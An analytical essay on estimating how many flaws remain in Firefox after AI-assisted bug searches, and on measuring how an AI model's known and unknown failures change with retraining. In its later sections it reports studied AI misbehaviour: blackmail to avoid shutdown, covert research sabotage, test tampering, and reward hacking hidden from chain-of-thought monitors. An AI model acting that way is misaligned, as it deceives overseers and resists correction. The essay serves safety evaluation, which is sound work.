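|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20–30 a month | about 1 |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month | about 2 |
| April 2026 | 423 | 14 |
| Firefox 159, 27 October | 167 | 12 |
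| Firefox 160, 10 November | 99 | 7 |
| Firefox 161, 24 November | 110 | 8 |

Two minor releases in November added three fixes, one listed in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159.0.1* (2026) and two in its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026). They brought the November total to 212, about half of April's but at least seven times the monthly rate in 2025.

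Some of the autumn finds came from OpenAI. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported on 7 November that the company's security model had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws, which Mozilla rated high severity, and that Mozilla had begun distributing the fixes. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), from October, credits at least six high-severity flaws to OpenAI's Amy Burnett. It names no tool, so these may or may not be among the 81.

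### What could explain the counts

At least five things could have raised or lowered these numbers, and different data would reveal each of them.

| Possible cause | Data that would show it |
|---|---|
| New code brought in more flaws | The date each flaw entered the code |
| Search tools improved | Results of old and new tools on one frozen version, with equal effort |
| Mozilla searched and repaired more | Computing time and staff hours for each month |
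| Releases became more frequent | The dates of each report and repair, as well as of the release |
| Mozilla changed how it publishes advisories | A count of distinct bugs instead of CVE identifiers |

The change in how Mozilla publishes flaws is the easiest to correct for. Mozilla used to group internally found memory-safety flaws under shared CVE identifiers, and in Firefox 150 three identifiers covered 316 bugs. According to the Firefox 158 advisory, every bug now gets its own identifier. This change in labelling alone would make CVE counts rise sharply between April and October. The table mostly avoids this problem because Mozilla's figures up to April count individual bugs, and the autumn CVEs should correspond roughly to bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since vendors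 don't have to assign identifiers to flaws they find themselves.

The newsletter also dates the faster release cycle to September 2026. Shorter intervals mean fewer fixes per release, even if the number per month stays the same. Firefox 150 appeared on a four-week cycle, so its 316 grouped bugs come to about 11 a day, compared with eight a day for Firefox 161. The count per release fell by about two-thirds, but the daily rate fell by only about 30%. The switch also brings some fixes forward, but only once. If developers repair nine flaws a day and the average wait for a release falls from two weeks to one, about 63 fixes reach users earlier.

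Fixes rose in April to about six times their March level. New code can't easily explain so fast a rise, and Mozilla describes the flaws as latent, meaning they were already in the browser. Its published sample of 12 reports includes a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one. But Mozilla chose the sample somewhat arbitrarily, so it doesn't show what share of the 423 flaws was old. Recording when each flaw was introduced, as the curl project does, would show this.

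Flaws found by older techniques allow a rough version of the old-tool comparison. About 37 of April's fixes came from fuzzing and other methods that did not use the AI system, while in 2025 all sources combined had produced 20 to 30 a month. If the browser had suddenly gained hundreds of flaws of the usual kinds, fuzzing should have found many more than it did. This supports better search as the main cause of the increase, although Mozilla gives no figures for how much fuzzing it did in either year.

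The effects of better tools and more effort are harder to separate, because Mozilla increased both. It began with small experiments using Claude Opus 4.6, then ran many searches in parallel, each assigned to one file, and later switched to Mythos Preview. More than 100 people contributed code, and fixes accumulated from earlier searches may have reached users in April. Mozilla says that newer models improve every stage, from finding a flaw to writing a test case for it, but it reports no comparison of the two models on the same files with the same budget.

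Work on the Linux kernel shows how much the number of flaws found can depend on the search method. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes a project at Arizona State University in which earlier GPT models found around 300 vulnerabilities. The number rose to around 600 when the researchers added workflows similar to those used with Mythos, and to about 1,000 when they trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities. The researchers could not report flaws as fast as they found them. In a case like this, people's capacity to do the work limits the number of reports or fixes, which may stay level while discoveries rise.

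A change in what counts as a security flaw is a less likely explanation for Firefox than for curl. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws from Mythos Preview high severity, or 66%. The figure for Firefox 159 was 108 of 167, or 65%, according to Security NEXT. The proportion of minor flaws therefore stayed about the same, although these figures don't cover 2025.

The decline since April also has several possible explanations. Mozilla may have removed many of the flaws its tools can find, cleared a backlog, or reduced its effort. Treating April and November as two searches in a removal design would give a meaningless estimate, because effort and tools changed, new code arrived, and developers fixed other flaws in the months between. The

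 formula would give 423² / (423 − 212), or about 848 flaws at the start of April.

### Will AI searches run out of flaws to find?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the new tools to favour defenders in the end. "There are only so many bugs to find," he said at an event reported in *How Anthropic’s Mythos has rewritten Firefox’s approach to cybersecurity*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April, calls the defects finite and predicts that developers will finally be able to find them all.

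Mozilla's first reason is that its engineers have found no category of vulnerability that people can discover and Mythos Preview can't. Its second is that they have seen no flaw from the model that an elite human researcher could not have found, which they attribute to Firefox's modular design, since people built it to be understandable. The first reason is useful because it suggests that the model has no large blind spot where people are strong. The second is weaker because it rests on flaws that the model found, and these can't show whether there are others that both people and the model miss.

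In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, Joshua Saxe (2026) makes a similar objection in general terms, arguing that nobody can infer that all the easy bugs are gone just because searches have stopped finding them. Saxe borrows a comparison from the security researcher Halvar Flake, who likened searching for bugs to fishing in a murky lake. When the fisher stops catching anything, the lake may be empty, or the fisher may need a net instead of a pole.

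Saxe also describes flaws that a tool cannot recognise from the code alone. For example, a hospital may allow only doctors with US citizenship to see certain records, while its program also lets nurse practitioners see them. If the rule appears nowhere in the code, a tool that reads only the code has zero probability of detecting the flaw. Firefox's record contains little evidence about such flaws, because most of the flaws fixed in Firefox 161 were memory errors, which a tool can recognise without information about an organisation's rules.

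Two weeks after predicting that developers could find every defect, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs. Its AI searches were still concentrated on files and functions that staff or automated signals had picked out, so flaws in other files had little chance of being found, however good the model was. Mozilla planned to scan new patches as they arrived, which should reduce the number of new flaws. It had already warned, in a footnote to its optimistic April post, that AI-written code could make bugs more complex as fast as tools get better at finding them.

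Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, who wrote the WeLiveSecurity article, hopes that discoveries will peak and then decline, but admits that he may be too optimistic. In his scenario, AI eventually works through the world's existing software, and after that only better models find new flaws in it. This fits the worked example, where the old tool was running out of flaws to find just before the new one found 118 more. Microsoft's monthly updates show no peak yet. Anscombe counts 169 vulnerabilities in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July, and 窓の杜 reported that November was the second month in a row with more than 1,000.

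The Firefox record supports Amodei and Mozilla in that the low counts of 2025 reflected weak search, and defenders have since removed hundreds of serious flaws that attackers could have found. But it doesn't show that few flaws remain. In November, Mozilla was still fixing seven or eight a day, and after months of searches with Mythos Preview, another company's model had just found 81 serious ones. Even a finite number of flaws can be very large, and Firefox gains new code every two weeks.

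A test on a frozen version would be more informative than another year of monthly counts. Mozilla or OpenAI could run GPT-6 Cyber on the last version before Firefox 150 and record every confirmed flaw, including those Mythos Preview had already found. Suppose it found 300 flaws. If 240 of them were among the 271 that Mythos Preview found, the two-search formula would give a total of about 339, and the two models would have found nearly all the flaws within their reach. If only 90 of them were, the estimate would be about 903. Either figure would probably be too low, because AI models tend to miss the same bugs.

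## What retraining does to an AI model's known and unknown failures

A developer who fixes a flaw in Firefox can point to the lines of code that caused it, but engineers can rarely trace an AI model's failure to a few of the billions of numerical weights that produce its behaviour. The model may also fail on one attempt and succeed on the next with the same input. Retraining adjusts many weights together, so one update can remove some failures, create others and change how often the rest occur. It can also alter the response to almost any request. The earlier limit on a new version's risk grows with the share of uses that change, so it is seldom low enough to be useful after retraining.

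Finding the same failure more than once still helps estimate how many failures a model has. But the analyst first has to decide what counts as one failure, and needs many attempts to learn whether a given failure is still there.

### Deciding what one failure is

A failure can be counted as a single input, a family of similar inputs, or an internal cause. Suppose two teams test a customer-service model that sometimes promises refunds against company policy. Each team logs 40 inputs that led to a wrong promise, and only one input is on both lists. When the inputs are grouped into families, such as late returns or opened software, the first team has ten families and the second has nine, with six in common. Engineers then trace all the failures to three causes, and each team has found examples of all three.

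| Unit | First team | Second team | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single input | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1,600 |
| Family of inputs | 10 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Internal cause | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Customers can word the same request in endless ways, so the number of failing inputs has no natural limit, and two teams seldom find the same one. Counting failures by cause would be the most useful way to predict what retraining will fix, but engineers usually have to guess at the causes. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) treats the underlying failure modes as unobservable. The categories researchers name are a noisy substitute, because their number depends on how finely the researchers sort the failures.

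Categories can also be too broad. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a collection that sorts the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. Two large searches would probably both find examples of every category, so the estimated number of undiscovered categories would be zero. A category as broad as "arithmetic mistakes" would remain after almost any retraining, however many individual mistakes disappeared.

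A family of inputs is usually the best compromise. Anthropic does something similar in a collection of misbehaviour by AI models. It starts with the clearest transcript of each behaviour, then uses nearby cases and frequency estimates to show how the behaviour recurs. Anthropic also notes that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and acts anyway. The failures in one family can therefore have two causes, and retraining may remove only one.

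For each family of failures, the log should record which inputs belong to it, the model's settings and instructions, the rule for judging a response, and the failure rate above which the failure counts as present. For example, an entry might cover requests for refunds after the deadline, with a threshold of 5% of attempts. If retraining cuts the rate from 30% to 3%, the log records the failure as gone, but a shop that receives 10,000 such requests a day would still promise 300 wrong refunds daily. The analyst should therefore report the failure rates alongside the count of failures.

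Settings and instructions belong in the definition because they can change the result. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge how relevant a document is to a search query. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.8% of the judgments that the older model had got right became wrong under one prompt, and 11.5% under a more complex one. Similarly, if a stricter judge takes over the grading between two versions, the log will show new failures even if the model's behavior has stayed the same.

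Even with a clear unit for counting failures, the total may have no limit. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that no finite list can cover a model's failures across all possible tasks. They assume, but do not prove, that a finite list is possible for a fixed deployment, where the kinds of task, tools, users and standards stay the same. They also propose that the number of known failure categories grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of observed failures. On their cautious figures, finding five more categories would take about 15 times as many observed failures. Their evidence is final category counts from published collections, and nobody has measured how such a count grows within one deployment. An estimate for a model should at least name the deployment it covers.

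### Failures that occur only some of the time

If a failure occurs with probability q on each attempt, a search that makes k attempts sees it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k

If an input triggers a failure on 5% of attempts, testers have a 5% chance of seeing the failure in one attempt, a 64% chance of seeing it at least once in 20, and a 92% chance in 50. The same model will therefore seem to have more failures when testers try each input more often.

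The number of attempts can also change which developer seems to be improving. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measures the gap between functionality and security in AI-written code across several versions of each developer's models. Google's newest models had narrowed the gap significantly when the test allowed 50 attempts, but not when it allowed one. For three other developers, the gap widened in the middle versions at 50 attempts but not at one.

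Changing a model's temperature, which controls how random its responses are, can also change how many inputs produce at least one failure while leaving the average failure rate the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested a model on 100 harmful requests at different temperatures. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual requests became much more spread out.

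Published results often mix counts of inputs with counts of attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. Anthropic reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful response, but not how many harmful responses there were in total. The failure rate per response could have been from 0.24% (four harmful responses) to 1.2% (20).

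### Replaying logged failures on each new version

A replay panel is a fixed set of logged failures that testers rerun on every new version. The share that recurs measures survival directly, whereas the Jolly–Seber model estimates it from later finds. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used such a panel for Google's Gemma models, replaying failures found in one generation against others. Resistance to attack did not improve steadily over the four generations.

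The main risk is a false death, in which a failure is still present but does not occur during the replay. A failure that occurs on 5% of attempts has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of not occurring in 20 attempts.

| Failure rate per attempt | Unseen in 20 attempts | Unseen in 60 attempts | Unseen in 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
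| 5% | 36% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 5% |

If a failure does not occur in 20 attempts, its rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Replaying 100 logged failures 300 times each takes 30,000 runs for every new version. That may be practical for short chats but not for agents that work for hours.

An easier correction is to replay the logged failures on the old and new versions at the same time. Suppose testers make 20 attempts at each of 100 logged failures on each version. On the old version, where all 100 are still present, 80 recur at least once. On the new version, 48 do. The raw survival rate is 0.48, but the replay detects only 80% of the failures that are present, so the corrected rate is about 48/80, or 0.6. This correction also accounts for failures that testers first found by luck, such as one that occurs in 2% of attempts but appeared on a tester's first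 try. The developers have to keep the old version available, with its original settings.

The correction assumes that the surviving failures occur as often as before, but retraining may make them rarer. If it halves a 5% failure rate, the chance of missing the failure in 20 attempts rises from 36% to 60%. A panel that records only "present" or "gone" therefore can't reliably distinguish a failure that has become rarer from one that has been removed. Estimating the rate of each failure, with its uncertainty, avoids this problem.

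False deaths can also make an estimate of the total too low, as failed repairs did in the earlier two-search example. The analyst can avoid this by counting repeat finds only among the failures that the panel confirmed.

Some failures disappear when a model is retrained and return in a later update. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports matched attacks on three successive Anthropic models. Robustness improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but the minor update Fable 5.1 lost most of that improvement. The three models also had weak points in different categories of harm. If a failure was absent from Fable 5 and returned in Fable 5.1, a standard open-population model would treat it as one that Fable 5's testers had missed. Testers should therefore keep replaying failures that seem to have gone.

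### Finding failures that an update creates

A panel of old failures cannot reveal new ones. A second panel, made up of inputs that the old model handled correctly, can reveal some of them. Researchers use the term *negative flip* for an input that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Negative flips correspond to births in capture–recapture.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) traces work on negative flips, inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, to a 2021 paper on image classifiers by Yan and colleagues. Xie and colleagues extended that work to language the same year. Developers have since tried several ways to reduce negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that limits the share of negative flips during training and pushes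 the new model to imitate the old one. Other methods keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers for each input.

A model's average score can rise even when an update introduces many new failures. In the relevance study, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved on version 3.1 but got 5.7% of the judgments that the older model had got right wrong. Suppose an update has the same regression rate on a test of 10,000 questions, and the number of correct answers rises from 9,000 to 9,200. The new model fails on 513 questions that the old model got right. It has 800 failures in all, so almost two-thirds of them are new, and the other 287 remain from the old model's 1,000.

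Some of these apparent new failures may be due to chance. If every input has a 5% chance of failing, about 5% of the inputs that pass in one run will fail in the next, even if the model has not changed. Running the old model twice shows how many results change by chance. Sheng and Lu made results repeatable by always taking the model's most probable next word fragment, but this examines only one of the many responses a user might receive. They report that Cacioli (2026) instead sampled several responses to each input to test whether the behaviour had changed.

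Sheng and Lu studied updates to four families of small open-weight models, using questions in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The old model's low confidence on a question only partly predicted a negative flip, where the updated model fails a question the old one got right. It became a weaker predictor as the tasks became harder, and no other signal worked best across all tasks and updates. A panel of questions the old model was unsure about would therefore miss many negative flips.

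Safety can get worse between versions too. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models on the same scenarios. Misbehaviour fell in five pairs and rose in four, including rises of 22.8 percentage points for a Grok model and 14.9 for a GPT model. Comparing only the first and latest versions can miss a temporary regression. In the study of AI-written code, three developers would have appeared to improve steadily on such a comparison, although their middle versions had got worse.

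Both panels contain only inputs that somebody thought of in advance. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that testers check for bypassing permissions. After an update, the agent may tamper with its own tests instead, which the permission tests will not detect. Each version therefore needs a fresh search for failures as well. When Anthropic searched in July 2026, for instance, it found AI models covertly sabotaging research experiments to which they objected, whereas its best-known earlier tests had looked for blackmail.

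The same paper recommends reporting the number of newly discovered failures separately from changes in risk. A better search finds more failures in any version, as it did in Firefox. Testers can check whether a newly found failure already existed by replaying it on saved copies of earlier versions. This is the closest equivalent to bisecting a program's history, though checking for a rare failure takes many attempts on each copy.

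### Why known failures disappear faster than unknown ones

The Jolly–Seber model assumes that logged and undiscovered failures are equally likely to survive. This assumption is doubtful because developers often train an AI model on the failures they have found. *ReSI* (2026), for example, proposes repeatedly probing the current model with automated attacks and adding every attack that draws an unsafe response to a dataset that guides the next round of safety training.

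This training may also remove related failures that nobody has found, or it may remove little beyond the logged cases. A replay panel made up of those cases cannot tell the two apart. An experiment can:

1. Before retraining, the analyst divides the logged failures at random into two halves.
2. The developers train on one half. They keep the other half out of the training data, and out of any system that scores the model's responses during training.
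3. Testers replay both halves on the new version, with the same number of attempts for each failure.

Suppose 100 known failures are split in half, and the model is retrained on one half while the other is withheld. After retraining, 5 of the 50 trained-on failures persist, a survival rate of 0.1, and 40 of the 50 withheld failures persist, a rate of 0.8. The undiscovered failures were not in the training data either, so their survival rate is probably much closer to 0.8 than to 0.1. With only 50 withheld failures, the 95% interval for the withheld survival rate is about 0.67 to 0.89.

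If the old version had 200 undiscovered failures, a survival rate of 0.8 leaves 160 of them, while a rate of 0.1 leaves 20. Pooling the two halves of the log gives a rate of 45/100, or 0.45, which leaves 90. The pooled rate matches neither group's rate and would change if the developers trained on a different share of the log.

The withheld half also provides an estimate of the new version's total number of failures. Suppose a fresh search finds 75 failures, including 12 of the 40 surviving withheld ones. With only those 40 as the marked group, the two-search formula gives 40 × 75 / 12, or 250. Using all 100 original failures would inflate the estimate to more than 500, because most of the failures used in retraining no longer occur.

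Of these 250 failures, 45 come from the old log and about 160 are old failures that nobody had found, so the retraining introduced about 45. An analyst who applied the 0.1 survival rate to undiscovered failures would estimate 185 new failures and might conclude that the retraining had done great damage. The total of 250 is based on 12 repeat finds and has a standard error of about 55, so the estimate of 45 is too imprecise to show that the retraining introduced any failures.

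The analyst must put each family of failures entirely in the training half or entirely in the withheld half. If one wording of a request is used in training and a close paraphrase is withheld, training on the first will probably fix the second, and results on the withheld half will make the training look more general than it is. Families that the analyst suspects share a cause should also go in the same half.

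Developers may be unwilling to leave serious failures out of training. They can block those failures in the product with a separate filter, then replay them on the model without the filter. Alternatively, they can withhold only minor failures, but then the result is weak evidence about serious ones. A withheld failure needs to stay out of training for only one round, and developers can train on it in the next if they withhold half of the newly found failures.

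Someone found the withheld failures, so they may differ from the undiscovered ones. If searchers and developers tend to think of the same kinds of case, training will cover the withheld failures better than the undiscovered ones, and the survival rate of the undiscovered failures will be higher than 0.8. A rough check is to compare withheld failures that several searches found with those that only one search found, which are harder to find. If the harder ones survive more often, the undiscovered failures probably do too.

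### Anthropic's experiments on narrow and broad training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that come close to this design. Earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

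| Extra training data | Amount (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

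Training a model on scenarios like those in the tests nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the tests but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on scenarios like the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

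The advice chats had a wider effect. In them, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so they differ considerably from tests in which the AI itself must act. Training on them brought the test result down to about 1% with 1/28 as much data, and the resulting model also did best on overall misbehaviour in the audits. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, also helped. In another experiment, combining them with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

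The result of about 1% after training on similar scenarios provides little evidence about other failures, because the three tests are then like the trained-on half of a log. The tests are more like the withheld half when the model is trained on advice chats, so the fall from 22% to 1% in that case suggests that undiscovered failures may have become rarer too. An analyst can't distinguish the two cases using only the test scores and has to find out what the training data contained.

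The experiments did not divide failures at random. The audits and the tests looked for different behaviour, and both measured how often a model misbehaves rather than how many distinct failures it has. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover. They also consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one known way of getting round a model's safeguards. The evidence is strong enough to reject the default assumption that known and unknown failures are equally likely to survive retraining, but each developer needs to withhold some of its own known failures from training to measure the difference.

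Whether a failure survives can change again when training continues. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but that training was itself aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic had automated researchers develop fixes for ten known alignment failures but did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Testers should run the final replay after all training has finished, on the version that users will receive.

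### Failures that training hides

Training can also make a failure undetectable without removing it. An open-population model then counts the failure as a death, because the search records are the same whether the failure is undetectable or gone.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed that this can detect reward hacking much better than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. In reward hacking, a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task. The researchers also examined the danger that training a model against the monitor could teach it to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

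In October 2026, Google reported an accidental example from a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. A penalty for shortcuts was also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

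In a comparable run without the mistake, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline.

The next table shows roughly what happened to the shortcuts themselves, for every 100 at the start, assuming that their total rose by 26%, in line with the suspicious features of the solutions. An analyst who counted hacking terms instead would conclude that most of the problem had gone.

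| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this assumption, the number of openly mentioned shortcuts fell by only about 10%, while the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled. The monitor's detection probability, the share of shortcuts it could have found by reading the reasoning, fell from 89% to 64%. An analyst who knows the new probability can divide the 80 mentioned shortcuts by 0.64 to recover the total of about 126. Without a separate check on the solutions, the analyst could not know that detection had changed.

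A model's reasoning may stop revealing its failures even when training penalises only its final output. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple artificial environments in which researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated. Its reasoning, which they did not penalise, stopped mentioning the cheating too.

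Developers can protect a survival estimate by keeping at least one detection method out of training, much as they withhold half of the logged failures. If the withheld method still detects a failure that the method used in training no longer does, the failure has become hidden. If neither method detects it, retraining is more likely to have removed it, although both methods may miss it for the same reason.

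A model may also behave better when its input looks like a test. The models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments could not have learned to recognize the blackmail scenario during their initial training, which ended before Anthropic published it. If a replay panel is used for years, later models could see its inputs in training, so testers should keep the inputs private and add newly written ones to each family.

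### What red-team results can establish

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One reproduced failure proves that the model can fail in that way. A search that finds nothing can only limit how often the failure occurs, and the strength of that limit depends on the number of attempts. Kaur calculates the chance that a model with a given failure rate passes every test:

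| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% |

Finding no harmful outputs on 520 prompts is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. The upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur argues that laboratories should publish this limit instead of reporting only that they observed no harmful outputs.

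The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but many test sets contain groups of prompts written from the same template, which a model tends to pass or fail together. With 25 prompts in each group and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 153 independent ones. Replay panels have the same weakness when they contain many paraphrases of a few failures.

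The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 requests from real users and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This is expected, since most users are not trying to cause harm, and the comparison did not measure how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. A developer who wants to apply the limit to a product needs evidence that the test requests resemble those the product receives.

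Human experts and automated attackers often adapt each attempt to the previous response. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the attempts depend on each other. To judge a campaign that finds nothing, the analyst needs to know how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to have the failure and against an acceptably safe one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the new model is unsafe by nine. If the rate against the safe model is 85% instead, it divides those odds by only 1.5.

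Comparing two versions takes more data than setting an upper limit on one version's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version. Chouldechova and colleagues say that a difference in attack success rates means little unless both tests use the same goals, standard of success and number of attempts. If testers gave the old version one attempt per request and the new version 50, the new version could look worse even if it were safer.
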